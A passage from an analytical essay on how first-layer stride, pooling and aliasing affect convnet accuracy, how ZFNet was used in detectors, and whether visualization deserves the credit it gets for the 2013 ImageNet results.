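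### Stride, pooling and the size of the grid

He and Sun's AlexNet result provides the missing baseline for the modified AlexNet described earlier, which kept the original first-layer filters but pooled later and had an error of 13.9%. Kaiming He worked on both papers, and the rebuilt ZFNet had an error of 14.8% in each, so the training was probably similar enough to compare their results. If so, moving the pooling lowered AlexNet's error by about 2.1 points, while ZFNet's redesign lowered it by 1.2.

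A second experiment by He and Sun avoids the extra computation that moving the pooling requires. They made the pooling layers take the maximum at every position and moved the stride to the next convolution. That convolution's filters then covered the full grid before the network discarded any positions. The number of multiplications in the convolutions stayed the same, and top-5 error fell by 0.3 to 1.0 points in all four networks they tried.

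Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, tested how the size of the input image affects accuracy. They trained CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, on images from 96 to 224 pixels wide, and accuracy rose roughly linearly with width. They then repeated the experiment while adjusting the first layer's filter size and stride to keep the grid after the first pooling the same size. Above some minimum width, most of the benefit of larger images disappeared. They concluded that larger images help mainly because they enlarge the grids in the deeper layers, and only a little because they contain finer detail.

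This experiment is also relevant to aliasing, although Mishkin and colleagues did not discuss it. Shrinking a photograph properly removes the fine patterns that a larger first-layer stride would alias. The larger images did not produce clearly worse results at the same grid size, which suggests that this aliasing was not seriously harmful. However, the extra detail in the larger images may have helped about as much as the aliasing hurt.

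The finding explains ZFNet's gain only in part, because the redesign enlarged the grid for layer 2 but not for the layers above it.

Mishkin's benchmark notes, *Conv1 depth*, contain a more direct test of how much a first layer with a stride of 4 preserves. They describe a version of CaffeNet with extra layers between the first convolution and its pooling. Some of these layers had 1×1 filters, which combine the 96 responses at one position without using neighbouring positions. Any improvement therefore had to come from responses the first layer had already computed.

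| Layers added after the first convolution | Top-1 accuracy, 1×1 filters | Top-1 accuracy, 3×3 filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| One | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| Three | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| Five | 51.4% | 55.1% |

Nine layers of 1×1 filters reached 51.6%, so the gain levelled off, but it still amounted to 4.5 points without any change to the stride or the 11×11 filters. The first layer's responses evidently contained useful information that the ordinary network lost in pooling or could not extract afterwards. A smaller stride might have preserved even more.

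### First layers since 2013

VGG-16, which appeared in 2014, reduced the first layer's filters and stride further than ZFNet had, to 3×3 and 1. Its top-5 error, as measured by He and Sun, was 9.3%. But it also has twice as many layers as ZFNet, needs about 13 times the computation in its convolutions and had more varied training images, so its success is little evidence about the effect of the first layer.

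ResNet, the deep convnet that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015, returned to ZFNet's 7×7 filters with a stride of 2, followed by max pooling with a stride of 2. Vision transformers, which came later, have much coarser first layers. They treat an image as a list of patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. The standard version cuts the image into non-overlapping patches of 16×16 pixels, which amounts to a convolution with 16×16 filters and a stride of 16.

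In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) altered a ResNet-50 step by step until it resembled a transformer, and called the result ConvNeXt. ResNet's first convolution has the same filter size and stride as ZFNet's. In one step, they replaced only that convolution and the pooling after it with a single, coarser layer of 4×4 filters and a stride of 4. Top-1 accuracy barely changed, going from 79.4% to 79.5%, averaged over three training runs.

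A stride of 4 in the first convolution is thus not harmful in every network. But the ablation did not reproduce AlexNet's situation, because the opening layers of both versions reduce resolution by a factor of four in each direction, in two steps in ResNet and one in ConvNeXt. AlexNet's opening layers reduce it by a factor of eight.

The number of filters also matters, so the table counts the values that the first convolution and any pooling directly after it pass to the rest of each network. For comparison, a 224×224 colour photograph contains 150,528 values.

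| Network | Filters in the first layer | Pixels between positions | Values passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96, 11×11, stride 4 | 8 | 69,984 |
| AlexNet with later pooling | 96, 11×11, stride 4 | 4 | 290,400 |
| ZFNet | 96, 7×7, stride 2 | 4 | 290,400 |
| VGG-16 | 64, 3×3, stride 1 | 1 | 3,211,264 |
| ResNet-50 | 64, 7×7, stride 2 | 4 | 200,704 |
| Vision transformer, base size | 768, 16×16, stride 16 | 16 | 150,528 |
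| ConvNeXt, at this step | 64, 4×4, stride 4 | 4 | 200,704 |

AlexNet is the only network in the table that passes on fewer values than the photograph contains. This count is a crude measure of information, since rectification sets many activations to zero and neighbouring values are often similar. But it fits the results of the experiments with later pooling, and it may explain why a stride of 4 could harm AlexNet but not ConvNeXt. Modern training may also make the first layer's design less important. Liu and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% with a newer training recipe alone.

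The 16-pixel patches of vision transformers seem to make the networks less accurate and harder to train. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) replaced the patch layer with a short stack of 3×3 convolutions, several with a stride of 2, that produced the same 14×14 grid. They removed one transformer block to keep the total computation equal. Top-1 accuracy rose by about one to two points, and the networks trained faster and depended less on the training settings. Their largest model, first trained on a bigger set of photographs, gained 0.6 points.

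To test whether the normalization and rectification in the new layers could explain the gain, Xiao and colleagues added both to the original patch layer, and the error rose slightly. The new stack is also deeper than the patch layer and has overlapping filters, so the gain can't be credited to its smaller strides alone.

More recent results suggest small effects. *E-ConvNeXt* (2025) reports that giving a ConvNeXt variant a ResNet-style first stage gained 0.5 points and added 0.5 billion operations per image. Combining that stage with a patch layer gained another 0.1 points without adding more operations.

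The effect of first-layer design on robustness depends on the test. In *Robust Principles* (2023), overlapping filters with a stride of 2 did better than 4×4 patches on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, and both beat the ordinary ResNet-50. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), larger patches improved results on robustness benchmarks but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs.

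Strides in later layers also affect accuracy. *Learning strides in convolutional neural networks* (2022) reports results for an 18-layer ResNet with different strides in three later blocks. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ranged from 48.2% for the worst combination to 66.8% for the best.

### Aliasing and small shifts of the image

Aliasing makes responses depend on a pattern's exact position, so researchers can look for its effects without projections by moving a photograph slightly and checking whether the prediction changes.

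Aliasing remains a problem in current networks. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes vision transformers, now the dominant design, as even more sensitive to image shifts than convnets. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies the patch grid as a distinct source of aliasing. Its method runs the unchanged trained model once for each of several grid positions, then realigns and averages the outputs, so computation increases with the number of positions.

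A network can thus be accurate and still be sensitive to small shifts, so ZFNet's lower error is not in itself evidence that it had less aliasing. This weakens one argument for the 2013 diagnosis.

Azulay and Weiss (2018) brought the issue to wide attention in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They found that moving or resizing a photograph slightly could drastically change a convnet's prediction, and they blamed architectures that ignore the sampling theorem, which sets the Nyquist limit. Training on shifted copies made the networks stable only for images very similar to typical training photographs.

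Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, tried the standard engineering remedy of blurring before sampling. For max pooling, this means taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result and then discarding positions. Ordinary max pooling, which keeps the larger value of each pair, reduces a row of activations that repeats 0, 0, 4, 4 to one that repeats 0, 4. If the row moves by one position, every output becomes 4.

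| | Original row | Row moved by one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max pooling | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| With blurring (weights ¼, ½, ¼) | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

With blurring, the average stays at 3 after the shift, whereas with ordinary pooling it doubles from 2 to 4. The individual blurred values still change, but by at most 1 instead of 4.

Zhang added blurring filters to VGG, ResNet and two other families of convnets and tested them on ImageNet. Predictions became more consistent between shifted copies of a photograph. More surprisingly, accuracy also rose, even though blurring discards detail. Blurring achieved much of the 1.2-point accuracy gain that came from doubling ResNet-50's depth to 101 layers, without adding any learned weights.

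ResNet-50's first layer has the same filter size and stride as ZFNet's, and blurring still helped the network. This supports the earlier suspicion that ZFNet's redesign did not remove all aliasing. But the test covered the whole network, so it does not show how much the first layer contributed.

In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Cristina Vasconcelos and colleagues placed fixed blurring filters only at selected points, chiefly where a network's own filters were too small to learn to blur. They report substantial gains on ordinary test images and larger gains on unusual ones, such as noisy or damaged photographs. They also argue that more varied training images alone cannot prevent aliasing, because some widely used layers lack the structure to prevent it.

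Whether a filter can blur enough to prevent aliasing depends on its width relative to the stride. ZFNet's first-layer filters are 3.5 times as wide as their stride, while AlexNet's are 2.75 times as wide and ConvNeXt's are exactly as wide. So although Zeiler and Fergus made the filters smaller, they left more room for blurring. But *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) points out that training may not encourage a network to use that room. Ribeiro and Schön measured aliasing in a ResNet34 that could in principle have implemented the filters needed to prevent it.

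In a separate experiment, Ribeiro and Schön trained a convnet to distinguish waves of different frequencies, and concluded that redundancy among its feature maps was important to its success. Such redundancy may be why ConvNeXt does well even though its first-layer filters are badly suited to blurring.

### ZFNet in object detectors

ZFNet's main practical use was in object detection, where a program finds and labels every object in a photograph. The R-CNN detector of 2013 took about 2,000 candidate regions from each photograph and ran AlexNet on each one separately. SPP-net, published in 2014, ran the convolutional layers once per photograph, then classified each region from the part of the resulting feature maps that the region covered. ZFNet was one of the networks that produced these maps.

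Regions differ in size, but the fully connected layers need a fixed number of inputs. SPP-net solved this with spatial pyramid pooling, which divides a region into grids of 6×6, 3×3, 2×2 and 1×1 cells and keeps the largest activation in each cell. The 50 cells give 12,800 values across ZFNet's 256 layer-5 maps, whatever the region's size. The same pooling also improves classification of whole photographs. He and Sun list a top-5 error of 14.1% for ZFNet with the pyramid, 0.7 points lower than without it.

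Faster R-CNN followed in 2015. It replaced the slow separate program for proposing regions with a small network that used the same feature maps. It could use either ZFNet, which was faster, or VGG-16, which was more accurate, as its feature extractor. In He and Sun's timings, a training step on 128 images took 0.54 seconds for ZFNet and 9.6 seconds for VGG-16, but the graphics cards and software differed, so the comparison is rough.

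VGG-16 and then ResNet replaced ZFNet as faster hardware made larger networks practical. Swin, a later transformer, starts from 4×4 patches and limits attention to local windows. In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported that ConvNeXt, which also starts from 4×4 patches, outperformed Swin at detecting objects in COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes.

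## The ImageNet 2013 result and the credit given to visualization

The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition was Clarifai, a company that Zeiler founded that year, according to TWIML AI's *Deep Neural Nets for Visual Recognition with Matt Zeiler* (2017). People often describe ZFNet as the winner, but Zeiler and Fergus entered separately under the name ZF and came third. Both teams credited visualization with helping them choose an architecture. Zeiler does not seem to have published Clarifai's network, so the claim that visualization helped the winning entry depends on his word.

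### Who entered what

The competition used the same photographs and classes as in 2012, so error rates from the two years are comparable. The table shows the best entry from each of the top five classification teams, counting only entries trained solely on the supplied images. The error rates come from ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*. The intervals come from the organizers' history of the competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recalculated each error rate on many random resamplings of the test images.

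| Team | Top-5 error | 99.9% interval | What the entry combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | 11.7% | 11.4–12.1% | Several convnets |
| NUS (National University of Singapore) | 13.0% | 12.6–13.3% | Convnets and older classifiers |
| **ZF** (Zeiler and Fergus) | 13.5% | 13.1–13.9% | Five convnets with four different architectures |
| Andrew Howard | 13.6% | 13.2–13.9% | Ten convnets |
| OverFeat (New York University) | 14.2% | 13.8–14.5% | Seven convnets |

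Clarifai's five entries took the first five places. The lowest error was 11.2%, but that entry included a network trained on 5,000 categories, which required outside data. A single Clarifai network had an error of 12.5%.

Clarifai's lead over NUS is too large to be chance, but ZF's lead over Howard could be chance, since it amounts to 44 of the 100,000 test images.

In the 2014 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus describe their model as "some way short of the winner", and for Clarifai they cite only the results page.

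ZFNet may not have been part of the ZF entry. Five ZFNets have a published test error of 15.3%, while an entry that ZF described as five models of the same size had an error of 14.1%. The training images might explain some of this gap, since ZF's entry description mentions randomly placed crops and the paper lists ten fixed ones. But neither source gives enough detail to tell whether the networks were the same.

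The confusion is understandable. Zeiler was on both teams, and Russakovsky and colleagues cite the visualization paper for both. ImageNet (2013) also lists Zeiler's talk at the competition workshop on 7 December under the paper's original title.

### What the teams wrote about visualization

Each team submitted a short description of its method. Zeiler wrote for Clarifai that a visualization technique based on the 2011 deconvolutional network made it "clearer what makes the model perform", and that he chose a "powerful architecture" on this basis. The ZF description says more cautiously that visualization "assisted" the choice of architectures.

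In their history, Russakovsky and colleagues write without qualification that Clarifai's architectures "were chosen using the visualization technique" of Zeiler and Fergus. They give no further evidence, and their wording is close to Clarifai's own description, so their account is probably not independent confirmation.

The descriptions still have some value as evidence because they date from the competition itself, not from later retellings. Fergus had also credited visualization, along with new regularization methods, in the abstract of his July 2013 talk. However, Zeiler was describing his own technique, and he did not explain which faults it had revealed or what he had changed as a result.

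Zeiler gave few other details about Clarifai's network. It had 65 million parameters and took ten days to train on one graphics card. He used dropout, subtracted the average training image, and trained on random 224×224 crops and their mirror images. He did not give the number of layers, the filter sizes or the strides. He completed his thesis in January 2014, and its visualization chapter does not describe the network. In *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (December 2013), Howard calls Clarifai's system "partially detailed" in the visualization paper, but does not specify which parts the paper covers.

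The published design leaves out something important. The best single network in the 2014 paper, a ZFNet with wider middle layers, had a test error of 16.1%, 3.6 points worse than Clarifai's single network. Error fell by about 5.7 points from a single AlexNet to a single Clarifai network, and ZFNet's gain of 1.6 points is less than a third of that. Even if visualization accounted for all of ZFNet's gain, most of Clarifai's improvement must have come from something else, or at least from discoveries that Zeiler did not publish.

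Visualization alone also can't explain why Clarifai beat ZF. Both teams used the technique, and Zeiler belonged to both, but Clarifai's single network had an error rate one percentage point lower than ZF's average of five networks.

### An earlier explanation for beating AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus did not at first connect their improvement over AlexNet with faults in its lower layers. The first version of their paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), presented a network that still had AlexNet's 11×11 filters and stride of 4. They had widened layers 3, 4 and 5 to 512, 1,024 and 512 feature maps and made the connections dense, which lowered top-5 error from 18.1% to 16.4%.

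The abstract of that version credits the ablation study, which removed and resized layers, with finding better architectures. It also introduces the visualization technique, but the sentence about better architectures follows the one about ablation. The sections on experiments and visualization do not mention aliasing, missing frequencies or dead filters.

In the abstract of a revised version, Zeiler and Fergus instead write that the visualizations, "used in a diagnostic role", allowed them to find better architectures. They had already made this revision by December 2013, when Howard cited a third version.

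Together, the versions provide a comparison that neither contains alone. The table gives top-5 validation errors for single networks.

| | AlexNet's first two layers | Redesigned first two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers of 384, 384 and 256 maps | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| Middle layers of 512, 1,024 and 512 maps | 16.4% | 16.0% |

Widening the middle layers helped about as much as redesigning the first two. Once the middle layers were wide, the redesign gained only 0.4 points. A larger network was therefore an alternative to the redesign, and it could be found without a deconvnet.

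The comparison is rough because each figure comes from one training run and the networks also differ in their connections. The first version doesn't mention the rule for rescaling dominant filters. In the wide network, the redesign lowered top-1 error from 28.7% to 18.8% on the training images but only from 38.3% to 37.5% on the validation images, so overfitting may have hidden some of the benefit.

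However, the redesign that Zeiler and Fergus later credited to visualization achieved nearly the same error with about half the computation and training time. By the counting method used earlier, ZFNet needs about 1.2 billion multiply-adds per image, compared with 2.4 billion for the wide network with AlexNet's first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus report 12 days of training for ZFNet and 24 for the wide network.

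It is not clear why the explanation changed. Zeiler and Fergus may have found the first-layer faults only after writing the first version, or known about them and left them out. The thesis contains both accounts. In the visualization chapter, Zeiler writes that analyzing individual layers led to better architectures, but in the conclusion he writes that the visualization work "revealed ways to improve performance".

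### Averaging, size and training

Averaging several networks lowers error because separately trained networks make partly different mistakes, but it did not decide who won in 2013. Clarifai's single network had an error of 12.5%, already lower than the 13.0% of NUS's best combination, and averaging lowered Clarifai's error by only another 0.8 points.

Averaging mattered more to the lower-ranked teams. NUS's convnets together had an error of 15.0%. Adding an older kind of classifier lowered this to 14.0%, even though that classifier had an error of 22.4% by itself. Adjusting the combination to each image lowered the error to 13.3%, and retraining on the validation images lowered it to 13.0%. ZF also benefited from variety. Its five same-sized models had an error of 14.1%, while its mixture of four architectures had an error of 13.5%.

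A larger network could explain some of Clarifai's lead, but the only published figure, a total of 65 million parameters, is only enough for a guess. That total is just 4% more than ZFNet's 62.4 million. But if the fully connected layers were the same size in both networks, Clarifai's convolutional layers had about 6.4 million weights, compared with 3.7 million in ZFNet. Zeiler and Fergus had found extra width most useful in the convolutional layers.

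A large network did not guarantee a low error. Minerva-MSRA, a team from Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities, tried networks with up to about 120 million parameters. Its entry with a "very large" convnet had an error of 21.7%, well above AlexNet's.

Training quality probably mattered too. A Berkeley team used AlexNet's architecture and nearly the same training, but without the colour changes, and had an error of 19.2%. A Beijing team using a similar network, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, had an error of 25.2%. The six-point gap is almost four times ZFNet's gain over AlexNet. Clarifai's low error could therefore reflect Zeiler's skill at training networks as much as the architecture he chose.

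### What Howard achieved with AlexNet's architecture

Howard's entry is the best evidence of how much a team could gain in 2013 without redesigning the network. He kept AlexNet's convolutional layers but changed how he prepared the images, made predictions and chose which networks to average.

Krizhevsky and colleagues had cut each training photograph down to a central square, then taken smaller crops from that square. Howard estimated that this discarded about 30% of the pixels. He took crops from the whole photograph instead, so that the training data might also include parts outside the square, such as a cat's tail. He also randomly varied contrast, brightness and colour by factors between 0.5 and 1.5.

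For testing, Howard combined the usual five crops and their mirror images with three image sizes and three overlapping square views, giving 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 90 versions of each photograph. Making 90 predictions per photograph is slow, so he also wrote a program that started with the most accurate version and repeatedly added whichever other version helped most. Ten versions chosen this way gave an error of 16.0%, compared with 15.9% for all 90.

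He then trained a second kind of network on patches 128 pixels wide that were enlarged to 224. This made objects appear larger, as if the photographs had twice the resolution. He started from the weights of a trained network, which cut training from 90 epochs to 30. One ordinary and one high-resolution network together had an error of 14.5%, the same as five ordinary ones.

| Howard's system | Networks | Top-5 error, validation |
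|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 1 | 18.2% |
| New training images, usual ten predictions | 1 | 17.4% |
| With 90 predictions | 1 | 15.9% |
| Five ordinary networks | 5 | 14.5% |
| Five ordinary and five high-resolution networks | 10 | 13.7% |

The networks in the last two rows have fully connected layers twice the usual size, but Howard found that doubling them lowered a single network's error by only 0.1 points. Almost all of the 4.5-point improvement therefore came from image transformations, higher resolution and averaging.

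A single AlexNet with Howard's transformations had a lower error than a single ZFNet, 15.9% compared with 16.5%. On the test images, his ten networks came within 0.1 points of ZF's best entry. The visualization-assisted architectures gave ZF no clear advantage over a competitor who had kept AlexNet's architecture, though ZF about matched his result with only five networks.

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that their architecture and Howard's transformations could easily be combined, and Howard expected his methods to improve Clarifai's system too. Clarifai's description mentions only ordinary crops and mirror images, so Howard's transformations probably don't explain its win. The architecture and the training are the most likely causes, but the quality of an architecture doesn't show how its designer found it.

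He and Sun showed a year later that visualization was not necessary for reaching this level. They compared architectures that required the same amount of computation and arrived at one that had an error of 11.8% and was 20% faster than AlexNet. Its error was nearly as low as that of Clarifai's winning entry, which averaged several networks, although He and Sun had the advantage of another year of published research.

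### The story as an argument for interpretability

The 2013 result soon became an example of why researchers should try to understand neural networks. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) argued that understanding current models should suggest ways to improve them. As an example, they said the deconvnet had suggested smaller filters, which had led to state-of-the-art performance on ImageNet in 2013.

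Zeiler and Fergus reported that visualization led them to use smaller filters, but the best published combination of those networks had an error of 14.8%, which would have come sixth in 2013 in place of ZF's actual entry. Clarifai had the state-of-the-art result, and no published source gives the size of its filters. Crediting visualization with the state-of-the-art result therefore combines Clarifai's result with ZFNet's. ZFNet alone is a better example of the benefit of visualization, since it improved on AlexNet and kept an advantage when He and Sun retrained both.

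Zeiler continued to present the technique as a way to design networks. insideBIGDATA's *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2016) introduces a talk he gave as Clarifai's chief executive and repeats the claim that diagnostic visualizations help to find architectures that perform "exceedingly well". *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (September 2025), a blog guide to the paper, still says that understanding what convnets learn led to better models.

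The ZFNet case is helpful as an argument for interpretability because it is much more specific than many claims that understanding a model is useful. Zeiler and Fergus named particular faults, made a change intended to fix them, and measured a lower error.

The main weakness in the case for visualization is that "Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" does not report how many other changes Zeiler and Fergus tried. A researcher who tests enough designs on the validation images will find a better one, whatever inspired each attempt. A fairer test would compare changes suggested by visualization with an equal number chosen without it, using the same amount of computation. One success can't show that visualization raises the success rate, especially when widening the middle layers worked about as well.

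The 2014 competition gives little support to the idea that visualization was driving progress. The winning error fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the winner, Google's GoogLeNet, as a deeper and wider network that combined features at several scales. They describe Oxford's entry, which came second with 7.3%, as an exploration of depth. They had credited visualization for Clarifai's result, but they do not mention it for either of these entries. They list Zeiler and Fergus's paper as the only reference for another 2014 entry, from the open-source project libccv. The entry's error was 16.0%, close to the 16.1% that Zeiler and Fergus had published for their wider network and far above Clarifai's.
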